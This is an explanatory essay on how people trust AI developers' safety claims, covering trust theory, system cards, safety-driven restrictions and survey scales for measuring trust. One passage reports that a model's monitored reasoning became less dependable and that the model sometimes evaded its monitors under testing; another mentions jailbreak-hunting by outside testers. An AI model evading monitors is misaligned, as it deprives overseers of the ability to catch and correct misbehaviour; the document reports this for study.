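# Trust in AI developers' safety claims and acceptance of changes made for safety

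## What does it mean to trust an AI developer's safety claim?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable models can help a person write software, design a drug or break into a computer network. The companies publish statements about how dangerous each model is and what they have done to contain it. They also restrict, delay or withdraw models, citing safety. Most people who have to act on these statements cannot check them. Psychologists, philosophers and management researchers have studied this problem for decades as a matter of trust, mostly among people who know one another.

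Real safety claims are narrower than "Our safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests." In its June 2026 model announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic cites an outside partner's finding that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards. What does someone risk by believing a claim like that?

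What it means to trust a developer's safety claim depends on who is trusting it. An engineer who builds models at the developer and believes the claim helps to release a model she will be partly responsible for. Many more engineers work elsewhere and build software on top of the models. If the claim is false, their product may help an attacker, and if the safeguards block too much, their customers' harmless requests fail for no reason the customers can see. An operator, meaning a business or organisation that offers a developer's model to others or uses it in its own work, risks its reputation and often its clients' data. For example, with Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including business traffic, and promised not to train new models on it. Users, who work or talk with the model directly, usually have the least information. A user may act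 on a bad answer, or find that a question about her own lab results has triggered a safeguard against biological weapons. If a safeguard fails to stop someone making a weapon, the victims may be people who have never used the product.

### Trust, reliance and checking

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) introduced what became the standard definition of trust. It defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, and being willing to take that risk is distinct from actually taking it.

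The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property, and a person can trust someone who lacks that property. A trustworthy developer is competent, honest, and concerned for the people who depend on it. Philosophers call trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when the other party is trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person can have either without the other. Someone who relies on convincing performance reports has justified trust, but it isn't well-grounded if the reports are forged. Trusting a trustworthy system on a hunch is well-grounded but not justified. An operator who studies a developer's test results carefully can therefore be justified in trusting a developer that isn't trustworthy.

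Reliance is the behaviour of using something and planning around it. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate with parties they distrust when they lack alternatives, or when someone else will punish the other side for cheating. Similarly, Baltes and colleagues note that many software engineers adopt AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy. They criticise studies, some with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that treat a high rate of accepted AI-written code as a measure of trust. Time pressure alone could produce the same rate, and a developer cannot infer trust from its usage figures either.

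The philosopher Annette Baier proposed distinguishing trust from mere reliance by how people react when things go wrong. People who trusted someone feel betrayed, or at least let down, while people who only relied on something, such as an alarm clock, feel disappointed.

A person can also have confidence in a mechanism that they can check. An engineer who has sent a thousand test requests through a safeguard and counted the failures needs less trust than one who has only read the announcement. Philosophers often go further and hold that, past some threshold, the more one monitors a person, the less one trusts them, whereas Mayer and colleagues' definition allows for trust with or without monitoring. This disagreement matters less for safety claims, because on either view checking reduces how much a person has to take on trust. Checking rarely removes the need for trust entirely, since the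 engineer still has to assume that the developer will run the same safeguard next month.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann used "confidence" differently, to mean never considering the alternatives, like someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon. Many chatbot users are probably in that state. They have never asked whether the safeguards work, so they have not decided to trust anyone.

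### Why more trust is not always better

Whether people should trust AI developers more depends on how trustworthy the developers are. Research on automation shows that people can trust too much or too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also describes paper mills where workers rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. By extension, calibrated trust in a company rises and falls with how trustworthy the company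 is.

Calibration alone is a coarse standard, so Lee and See also ask how finely a person's trust follows differences in ability (resolution) and whether it attaches to particular functions (specificity). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, shows why specificity matters. It reports that Astra withstands attempts to bypass its safeguards much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and keeps more reliably to the limits of its tasks. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour, has become a less dependable guide, and that the model sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when testers pushed it to. Somebody who believes these reports should trust Astra's refusals more and the monitoring less, a difference that a single overall level of trust in "Astra's safety" would hide.

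Calibration is harder to apply to AI safeguards than to autopilots. On every flight, a pilot sees whether the autopilot works. A safeguard against biological weapons might fail once, years from now, and a year without incident could mean that the safeguard is strong or that nobody tried to get past it. People can hardly base their trust in such a safeguard on outcomes, so they have to base it on the quality of the evidence, most of which the developer produces.

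### The model, the company and the overseers

The trust chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. A person may trust either for its competence or for its alignment, which roughly means being on the person's side. The chapter calls for measures in the design of assistants, in company practices and in third-party governance. The public also has to judge whether to trust those third parties, since a regulator, an auditor or a government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute may lack expertise or independence from the industry.

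Some philosophers deny that a model is something people can trust. Baltes and colleagues cite Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and dismissed the term "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense; other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to fit AI systems. Lee and See's definition also applies to automation. But Baier's test supports the sceptics on one point. When a safeguard fails, the model has at most disappointed its users, while a company that knowingly overstated the safeguard has betrayed them. Believing a safety claim involves trusting the company that makes it, even when the claim is about a machine.

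Someone can trust a model, its developer or a regulator without trusting the other two. For example, a law firm might use a chatbot to draft contracts. After checking its drafts for six months, the lawyers trust the model with this job. The partner responsible for client data does not trust the developer, because she doubts that it will delete the firm's records on the promised date. She signs the developer's contract anyway, since she expects the data protection authority to discover any failure to delete them and impose a ruinous fine. Her trust in the authority substitutes for trust in the developer. If the authority were weak, the firm would have to trust the developer or go without the chatbot.

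Trust in a model also differs from trust in its developer within a single product line. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version and hands certain risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to selected partners. Any difference in risk between them comes from the safeguards and Anthropic's choice of customers, so believing that this arrangement is safe means trusting Anthropic to get both right.

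### Three kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement about a model's risks, its safeguards or the developer's own conduct. Outsiders can check some claims much more fully than others, depending on the subject.

Outside testers can partly check claims about a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A single success by testers disproves a claim that a model lacks an ability, but repeated failures don't prove the claim, because a better tester might have succeeded. Safeguards also limit what outsiders can learn. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks with its safeguards switched on, so an outsider who repeats those tests on the public version learns about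 the safeguards but little about the underlying model. To test the model itself, outsiders need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

Claims about safeguards are the easiest to test because anyone with an account can send a request and see the response. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders for breaking Fable 5's safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a person use the model as if the safeguards were absent. The UK's AI Security Institute then made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests, and Anthropic disclosed both results in the same announcement. Outside tests can therefore raise or lower a reasonable person's confidence in a claim. But some safeguards are hidden from customers, such as the later detection of abuse that OpenAI combines with automated filters and refusals trained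 into the model.

The imaginary claim about "nearly all dangerous requests" is vague because it doesn't specify which requests were tested, who wrote them, or how many attempts were made. The partner's perfect score for Fable 5 covers single messages, but a determined attacker would send hundreds. Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any intervention by the safeguards. That figure measures how rarely customers were interrupted, and the share of dangerous requests that slip through could still be high or low.

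Claims about the developer's conduct and promises are the hardest to check. OpenAI says that it isolates Astra more strictly inside the company, encrypts saved copies and will not use such a model internally until it has passed an alignment evaluation. Anthropic says that it logs every instance of staff access to the customer data it retains. Customers cannot confirm any of this. Only an insider, an auditor with real access or a regulator with the power to demand records can. Promises with a visible result are easier to check. In June Anthropic said that it aimed to reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its safeguards flag as dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related interventions. The percentage comes from the company's own testing, but a student who had been asking the same biology questions since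 June could notice the difference.

### System cards

All three kinds of claim appear in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out with the models on 9 June. A revised version two days later corrected several mislabelled figures and the reported setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one benchmark. The corrections were small, but anyone who quotes a system card should note which version they read.

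The developer decides what goes in its system card. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) argues that AI companies disclose broad categories but withhold the details because secrecy protects them from lawsuits and competitors. Its evidence is more about training data than safety tests, and OpenAI's admission about Astra's monitoring shows that a developer will sometimes publish bad news. Outsiders can't see what a company left out, but they can judge how much of a card they could verify in principle. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the Centre for AI Security and Safety did this for the Fable 5 card. The centre compared the card's transparency and verifiability with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not assess the models themselves.

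### What developers change in the name of safety

Developers also cite safety claims as grounds for action. A safety-driven change is a change in who can use a model, what it will do or whether it is available, which the developer makes for a stated safety reason. The main ones are these:

- A safety classifier, a smaller automated system, flags requests or answers that it judges dangerous, and a fallback sends the flagged request to a less capable model.
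- Restricted access limits a model to selected customers, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software in April 2026.
- Identity checks open a model, or a less guarded version of it, to people who can show who they are or what work they do.
- Rerouting moves a conversation to another model that the developer considers safer for the subject, which need not be a weaker one.
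- A delay holds a model back until the developer has better safeguards or more test results.
- Retirement takes a model away from people who already use it.
- A pause in training stops work on a model that the public has usually not yet seen.

A developer that makes a change of this sort usually also claims that the alternative was worse. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and said in August that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. A biologist could confirm the block by asking a question, but she had no way to confirm the length of the delay or that a narrower block would have been unsafe in June. She might have kept her subscription only because her laboratory had no better option, and she would have looked the same in Anthropic's usage figures as a colleague who believed the explanation.

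## How do perceived competence, benevolence and integrity shape trust?

A biologist might doubt Anthropic's reasons for blocking her questions because she thinks the company lacked the skill to build a narrower block, cared little about biologists, or gave an untrue account of the delay. Evidence that resolves one of these doubts may not resolve the others. Mayer and colleagues built their 1995 model of trust around the same three perceptions, which they call ability, benevolence and integrity.

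### From perception to risk

Ability, or competence, covers the skills that matter in a particular domain. A manager may trust an analyst with a technical task but not with phoning an important customer. A developer could likewise be excellent at training models but poor at working out how criminals will misuse them.

Benevolence is the extent to which a person believes that the party they are trusting wants to do good to them, apart from any profit. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. The goodwill has to be directed at the person who trusts, and a developer might care a lot about the public but little about a particular customer.

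Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A company that always put profit first would be consistent, but most customers would not credit it with integrity because they reject that principle. People judge integrity by past behaviour, what others report, signs of a sense of justice, and whether actions match words.

The three perceptions can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could ruin the protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues are less sure how low one factor can go when the others are high. They describe a capable manager who treats other people badly but is devoted to one employee. Whether that employee should trust him, they say, depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust, a stable general willingness to trust others that varies with personality,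 upbringing and culture. Propensity matters most before a person knows anything about the other party, and it continues to affect how they interpret what they learn later. It may largely determine how much someone who has never read a system card trusts an AI developer.

Together these produce trust, and the person takes a particular action when that trust is greater than the action's perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues define perceived risk narrowly, as the gains and losses the person expects for reasons unrelated to the other party. A hospital and a student could therefore trust a developer equally and act differently, since the hospital would be handing over patient records and the student an essay. Trust and perceived risk have no common unit, so the comparison describes the decision but can't be used to calculate it.

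The outcome of trusting a developer changes how people see its competence, benevolence and integrity, and so how much they trust it next time. A good outcome improves these perceptions and a bad one damages them, but people have to decide which perception the outcome bears on. If a safeguard fails, customers may conclude that the developer was unskilled or that it was dishonest, and the developer would need to repair trust differently in each case. This feedback has little effect for safeguards against rare dangers, because customers have few outcomes to learn from.

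Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence to matter more once the two sides have dealt with each other. An ordinary chatbot user may never reach that later stage, since she never deals with anyone at the developer. Research on virtual teams, whose members do not meet, is relevant to her situation.

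### Controls, and trust in a whole company

Controls such as audits, contracts and laws affect both trust and risk. The 1995 article warned that a strong control system could stop trust from developing, because people would put good behaviour down to the controls. In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis argued that trust and control can also work together. When the perceived risk is greater than the trust, a control can lower the risk until the existing trust is enough. Their earlier warning still applied to very strong controls.

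If an outside auditor had the power to stop a release, customers would have less to take on trust, so more of them might use the model. But after two years of careful releases, they still wouldn't know how the developer would have behaved without the auditor. If a new government then abolished the auditor, customers might trust the developer no more than they did at the start.

The 1995 paper cautioned that its model, which described one person's trust in another within an organisation, might not hold elsewhere. A 2007 paper by the same researchers argued that the same three factors also apply to trust between groups and between organisations. Studying AI developers with the model requires that extension. However, a developer's safety researchers may care about the public while its sales staff care about the quarter's revenue, and an outsider cannot easily tell which group decided when to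 release an AI model. Managers also leave, and their successors may not feel bound by their promises.

### One claim, three verdicts

Suppose a developer announces a new safety classifier for its model. It says the classifier caught 99% of dangerous chemistry requests in testing and flags only 1 in 200 harmless chemistry questions. The developer also promises to delete flagged conversations after 30 days.

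An engineer in Brazil has built a tutoring app on the model. She has followed the developer's research for years and believes its staff are honest and want her app to succeed. But she doubts the developer's competence in this domain, because the testers wrote their questions in English and her pupils write in Portuguese with plenty of spelling mistakes. At the claimed error rate, about 100 of the 20,000 chemistry questions her app handles each day would be wrongly flagged. If the true rate for her pupils is 1 in 20, the number would be 1,000. She keeps the app on the older model until she has run a month of real questions through the new one.

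The operator is a chain of pharmacies whose staff use the model. Its compliance officer accepts the test results and thinks the developer values the chain's business. Last year, however, the developer promised three months' notice of any change to the model and gave nine days, so he doubts its integrity and doesn't believe the promise about deletion. He signs only after his lawyers have added a penalty and a right of inspection, which lower his risk but don't change his opinion of the developer.

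The user is a retired chemistry teacher who develops photographs at home. She believes every figure in the announcement, and the promise too. But the classifier keeps flagging her questions about darkroom chemicals, and the company offers no way to appeal. She doubts the company's benevolence because she concludes that it chose a strict setting to avoid bad headlines, without considering how it would affect people like her. She rejects the change even though she believes the claim, but she still uses the chatbot for recipes, where she has little to lose.

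Test results in Portuguese would reassure the engineer but not the compliance officer or the teacher. The compliance officer would need to see the developer keep its promises for a while. The teacher might trust the developer again if it added an appeal button and a person answered the appeals, even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

### How much does each perception matter?

Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, combined the results of 132 independent samples of adults in work or other task-focused settings to test whether each factor still predicts trust when the others are held constant. Two numbers summarize their results for each factor. The correlation measures how closely the factor and trust go together, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The separate effect is the difference in trust, in standard deviations,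 between people who differ by one standard deviation on that factor but are alike on the rest.

| Factor | Correlation with trust | Separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

All four separate effects were statistically significant, which supports the model, in which each factor contributes separately to trust. Perceived competence, benevolence and integrity correlate with trust almost equally. Their separate effects are much smaller than these correlations because people who think a manager is capable usually also think the manager is honest and kind.

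These perceptions overlap so much that a statistical model has trouble separating their effects, so the 0.15 doesn't show that honesty hardly matters. In a later step of the same analysis, integrity even appeared to be associated with worse job performance, and Colquitt and colleagues suggested that the overlap might have produced that result. The correlation between integrity and trust also varied widely across samples and was stronger for trust in leaders than for trust in coworkers. A customer's relation to a developer is more like an employee's relation to a leader than to a coworker, since a developer can change the product without asking.

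The large effect of ability on trust may not carry over to AI developers either. Employees can watch a manager work every day, but customers rarely see how well an AI developer searches for dangerous behaviour. They can see whether its chatbot writes good code, and they may be judging the developer's safety work by that.

The figures also depend on how researchers sort qualities into factors. Colquitt and colleagues counted openness as a sign of benevolence, and promise-keeping and fair procedures as signs of integrity. Under that scheme, a frank system card would count mainly as evidence that the developer cares about its readers, though many readers would take it as evidence of honesty.

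In the 1995 model, all three perceptions affect behaviour through trust. The meta-analysis only partly supports this. Trust correlated at 0.42 with risk-taking, which included delegating an important task and choosing not to monitor someone, but perceived ability and integrity still predicted risk-taking when trust was held constant. An operator might therefore hand more of its work to a developer it sees as capable than its trust alone would suggest, which is another reason not to infer trust from usage.

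### What employees, clients and investors look for

The engineer, the compliance officer and the teacher have different connections to the developer, as well as different doubts. Pirson and Malhotra (2007), in *What Matters to Whom?*, proposed that people's connection to an organisation determines which qualities they care about. They sorted stakeholders by how intensively each deals with the organisation and whether each is inside or outside it. They counted investors as insiders because investors have chosen to join.

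They therefore predicted that people with little contact with the organisation would look for integrity and transparency, because these people know little about its motives. People with intensive contact would still want integrity, but also reliability and benevolence, which they have had the chance to observe. Insiders would care about managerial competence, meaning whether the leaders can keep the organisation running and competitive, and about whether the organisation's values match their own. Outsiders would care about technical competence, such as the quality of the product. Employees would therefore look for good management and concern for their welfare, clients for a product that works, and investors for good management and openness about how managers make decisions.

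Pirson and Malhotra's 2011 article, *Foundations of Organizational Trust*, tested a revised version of the framework on 1,298 people from four stakeholder groups in four organisations. The qualities that mattered did vary systematically between the groups, and the results strongly supported sorting people by the depth of their relationship with the organisation and by whether they are inside or outside it. *Unconventional Insights for Managing Stakeholder Trust*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that customers said a company's technical competence strongly influenced their trust. Four organisations are a narrow base for conclusions about companies in general, and the framework leaves out people who have no dealings with an AI developer but could still be harmed by its product.

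Under this framework, an engineer employed by an AI developer and an engineer who builds on its models belong to different groups. The employee has tied her career to the company's survival and may care whether its leaders share her values. The outside engineer is a client, and she may care more about whether a classifier works in Portuguese than about the chief executive's convictions. A delay for safety reasons could also raise trust among clients who saw it as a sign of care over the product, and lower it among investors who thought it meant the managers were falling behind competitors.

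### Shared values and past performance

Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist developed a rival account in the 2000s, called the trust, confidence and cooperation model. They use "trust" only for a willingness to rely on others whose intentions and values seem similar to one's own. "Confidence" is the belief, based on experience or evidence, that events will go as expected. Either can lead people to cooperate. Like the philosophers who deny that people can trust a model, Siegrist holds that people can have confidence in a machine but can trust only persons and person-like institutions.

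Shared values are close to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity, which already requires the trusting person to accept the other party's principles. The two accounts differ on performance. In the three-factor model, good test results raise perceived ability and therefore trust. Earle and Siegrist would expect them to raise confidence much more than trust. They also argue that people interpret a performance record according to how they see the other party's values. Someone who believes that a developer wants the wrong future might then discount even a perfect score. Under the three-factor model, the same critic could fully accept that the developer is skilled and distrust it for other reasons.

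Earle and Siegrist's account and the three-factor model should also differ in their predictions for new situations. Confidence depends on the future resembling the past. When a developer releases an AI model with new capabilities, its record is less informative, and Earle and Siegrist's account implies that people will rely instead on whether they share the developer's values. The three-factor model allows perceived competence a larger role, provided that people think the developer's skills extend to the new dangers.

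Benevolence perhaps shows most clearly how the three-factor model differs from the view that trust rests on shared values. A campaigner for poison prevention might strongly approve of strict chemistry filters, then find that they severely disrupt her own charity's helpline and that the developer ignores her letters. She still shares the developer's values, so if trust rests on shared values, hers should survive. On the three-factor model it should fall, because she has learned that the developer doesn't care about her.

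The meta-analysis seems to favour the three-factor model, since ability had the largest separate effect on trust. Earle and Siegrist could reply that some of the questionnaires measured what they call confidence, so part of the dispute is about words. But the two accounts do make different predictions about the campaigner, and a researcher could test these by varying a developer's values and its treatment of the respondent separately.

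### Does trust make people see less risk?

The 1995 model defines perceived risk separately from the other party, so someone can see a risk clearly and still take it if their trust is high enough. The model therefore does not need the assumption, common in research on why people adopt new technology, that trust works by making the technology seem less dangerous.

A Chinese survey allows a partial test. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) draws on 10,294 valid responses from face-to-face household interviews across 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers asked about trust in automated technology, the benefits and risks of AI, and the acceptability of eleven applications, from household robots to virtual companions. The main analysis excluded people who answered "do not know" to key questions, which left 6,617.

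Only one part of trust, the belief that automated systems are benevolent, was associated with lower perceived risk, with an effect of about −0.20. Belief in their competence or integrity made no detectable difference. People with a more trusting stance, meaning a general openness to relying on automated technology, saw slightly more risk (an effect of about 0.07) and slightly more benefit. Those who saw more risk were, if anything, a little more willing to accept AI, though expected benefits predicted acceptance far better.

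*Beyond Risk Reduction* calls this combination of openness and continued scrutiny "vigilant trust". One explanation it offers is that open-minded people take in more information about AI and so notice more of both its advantages and dangers. Another is that the expected benefits outweigh the risks people see, and a third is that people in a country where AI spreads quickly with official support treat risk as a normal part of progress. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because each person answered it only once.

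The evidence for vigilance is weak. No question measured it directly, so the researchers inferred it from the pattern of answers. Somebody who agrees that AI threatens jobs or privacy is aware of a risk, but may not be watching for it or checking anything. The effect of 0.07 is also small enough that a habit of agreeing with survey statements might account for some of it. The survey measured competence, benevolence and integrity with only one question each. The main analysis excluded more than a third of the valid respondents, and those who don't know what to think about AI may trust differently.

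The survey also asked about automated technology in general, not about any company. A trusting stance towards machines is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call propensity than to trust in a particular developer. The results do undermine the assumption that trust always lowers perceived risk, and they fit the older model, in which people accept a risk they can see. But they don't establish that people who trust Anthropic or OpenAI read safety claims more carefully.

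### When a skilled company profits

Benevolence was the only belief in the Chinese survey associated with lower perceived risk, and it is also the belief that a commercial interest threatens most directly. It is defined by what the other party wants for the trusting person, apart from profit. A company can make money and care about its customers, but profit is a second possible explanation for everything it does. A developer that restricts a model may be protecting the public, but it may also be saving on computing, moving customers to a more expensive plan or avoiding lawsuits.

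Mayer and colleagues cite early research on persuasion in which people seemed less trustworthy if they had something to gain by lying. A developer gains by saying that a model is safe enough to sell, and may also gain by saying that a model is too dangerous to release, because this implies that the model is powerful. A suspicious customer can therefore find a selfish motive behind either statement.

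Skill does not remove the suspicion. In the mentor example, a person of great ability and known integrity may still not hear about an employee's mistakes, because the employee doubts he would protect her. Skill can even increase the suspicion. Customers may blame clumsiness when an inexperienced company blocks too many harmless questions, but if the best engineers in the industry do it, customers are more likely to think the company could have done better and chose not to.

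The cost of a change to the developer helps people tell the motives apart. Pirson and Malhotra suggest that customers may trust a firm more after it voluntarily recalls products it suspects are defective, and less after a forced recall. By the same reasoning, a developer that postpones a launch and loses three months of sales gives better evidence of concern than one that saves money by blocking expensive requests. If a regulator ordered the delay, customers would have less reason to suspect the developer's motives or to give it credit.

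A restriction that costs a developer money can still make the people it inconveniences see the developer as less benevolent. The retired teacher might accept that the developer gave up revenue to make poisoning harder, and conclude that it cares more about strangers than about her. The developer could answer that preventing a death justifies refusing a few questions. She may even agree, and still want to know why she was given no way to appeal a refusal.

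Some customers don't need the developer to be benevolent. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate without trust when the other side's own motives lead it to do what they want. A pharmacy chain that can take its business elsewhere gives the developer a reason to keep the model working, even if the developer doesn't care about the chain. People who aren't customers can't apply this pressure. Someone whom an attacker might poison with a chatbot's help, for example, has to rely on the developer's concern for strangers or on the law.

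## How is trust in a developer measured?

A pollster could ask the pharmacy chain's compliance officer and the retired chemistry teacher to rate their trust in the developer from 1 to 7. Both might answer 3, he because of a broken promise and she because she has no way to appeal. The developer would see two low ratings but not the reasons for them. Researchers therefore usually ask several questions about each thing they want to measure and combine the answers into a score. They call the set of questions a multi-item scale, and each question or statement in it an item.

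### Building a scale

Researchers start from a definition. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, an item about whether the developer has good engineers belongs on a different scale, one for perceived competence. They then write more items than they need, ask experts to look for ambiguous ones, and try them out on a small group. For example, somebody building a scale for a developer's integrity about safety might have people rate these statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

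- This company would tell the public if one of its safeguards failed.
- This company reports bad test results as openly as good ones.
- This company keeps its promises about safety.

Next, researchers collect answers, preferably from a few hundred people, and look at which ones rise and fall together. The standard method is factor analysis, which finds a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations between items. An item's loading shows how strongly it is related to a factor. If people who say the company keeps its promises also say it is open, but their ratings of its engineers follow a different pattern, the analysis will produce two factors. Researchers usually drop an item that loads weakly on every factor or strongly on more than one.

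In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the data to estimate how many factors there are. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the factor structure beforehand and test how well it reproduces the correlations in the data, ideally with people who weren't in the exploratory step. They also check the scale's reliability, meaning how little random error affects the scores, and its validity, meaning whether it measures what they intended.

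### Cronbach's alpha

The most common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with k items, the formula is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. The table gives invented answers from five people to the three statements about integrity.

| Person | Admits failures | Reports bad results | Keeps promises | Total |
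|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Variance | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 40 |

The item variances add up to 15, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 15/40), or about 0.94. If the three answers were uncorrelated, the totals would have a variance of 15 and alpha would be 0. The variance is 40 because people who give a high rating on one item tend to give high ratings on the others. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7.

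Alpha also depends on the number of items. If the items have equal variances and an average correlation of r, the formula becomes α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where k is the number of items. Four items with an average correlation of 0.27 have an alpha of 0.60, and eight such items have an alpha of 0.75. The longer scale is more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. But a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures trust, since five nearly identical questions about a chatbot's politeness would also have a high alpha.

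### Scales about the maker

*The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) turned the three-factor model into a questionnaire about the top managers of a small plastics manufacturer. Employees rated the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity on five or six items each, and their own trust in the managers on four more. In a confirmatory factor analysis, a model that treated these as four separate factors fitted the answers better than one that treated every item as a measure of the same general opinion.

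Alpha was between 0.82 and 0.89 for ability, benevolence and integrity, but only about 0.60 for trust. Mayer and Davis attribute the low figure for trust mainly to the shortness of the scale, but the same four items had reached 0.82 in earlier research, so length can't be the whole explanation. Low reliability mostly makes real differences harder to detect, but the scale still detected one when the company brought in a better system for appraising staff. Trust rose by 0.36 points on the five-point scale among employees who had been appraised under the new system, and by 0.03 among those who had not.

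A researcher could replace "top management" with the name of an AI developer. But Mayer and Davis require the trusted party to be specific and identifiable, and one respondent might take "OpenAI" to mean its chief executive while another might think of the chatbot.

Customers of online shops are closer to chatbot users, because they deal with a company through a screen. In *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce*, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar (2002) separated beliefs about an online vendor from the intention to depend on it, for instance by sharing personal information or acting on its advice. In one item, respondents rate whether a site called LegalAdvice.com "is competent and effective in providing legal advice". In *Individual Trust in Online Firms*, Bhattacherjee (2002) built another scale around ability, benevolence and integrity. Both scales measure trust in the company,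 but applying them to AI developers takes more than changing the company's name. An item about legal advice needs new wording to apply to safety testing, and new wording can change a scale's reliability and validity.

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults in 2023 included questions about the makers of AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, averaged three of them into a score for trust in the industry, with an alpha of 0.76:

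- how far the respondent trusts the companies involved in AI systems, from 1 to 7
- whether the respondent trusts the creators of large language models to put safety over profits
- whether the respondent trusts the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions

Putting safety over profits is a matter of benevolence or integrity, and keeping control is a matter of competence. Someone could have great confidence in a developer's engineers and still answer no to the item about control, because nobody can vouch for every future version.

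All three items are about the maker, but the combined score correlated at 0.67 with a separate measure of trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. The two measures share about 45% of their variance. People who trust the makers usually trust the technology too, but a researcher who measured only one attitude would often be wrong about the other.

### Scales about the model

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, developed the PT-LLM-8, an eight-item scale about the language model that each respondent uses most. People rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust it to do the following:

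- give accurate information
- keep personal data secure
- answer without bias
- avoid harmful content
- perform well across topics
- explain how it produces its answers
- use feedback to correct errors
- comply with the law

The researchers randomly split 752 users in the United Kingdom in half. In the exploratory half, one factor accounted for 64% of the variance and the next for only 8%, which supports adding the eight ratings together to form a single score. Alpha for the whole sample was 0.90.

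The confirmatory half gave weaker support. The RMSEA, a common index of misfit, was about 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.08, even after the researchers allowed for some extra correlations between items. They attributed the high value to a known bias of the index in small models, and simulated 2,000 sets of answers assuming their model was correct. But 95% of the simulated values fell between about 0.05 and 0.08, so chance and bias would seldom produce 0.09.

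Respondents gave their model an average of 7.9 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for keeping their data secure, a difference that can't be seen in the total score. The item about data is also partly about the company, since the company decides how long to keep a conversation. Yankouskaya and colleagues likewise interpret the item about feedback as a belief that developers take responsibility for errors, although it mentions only the model. A respondent who trusts the model but not its maker would have trouble answering either item.

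*Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the security and privacy conference SOUPS, reports a survey of 123 people in the United States about trust, fairness and risk. All the items were about chatbots in general, not their makers. To measure trust, the researchers adapted a scale that others had validated with AI agents such as Apple's Siri. The scale's competence factor did not reappear in this survey, which left factors for benevolence, personal risk and reliability. A sample of 123 is small for a test of this kind, but the result is a reason to re-test any scale borrowed from another technology.

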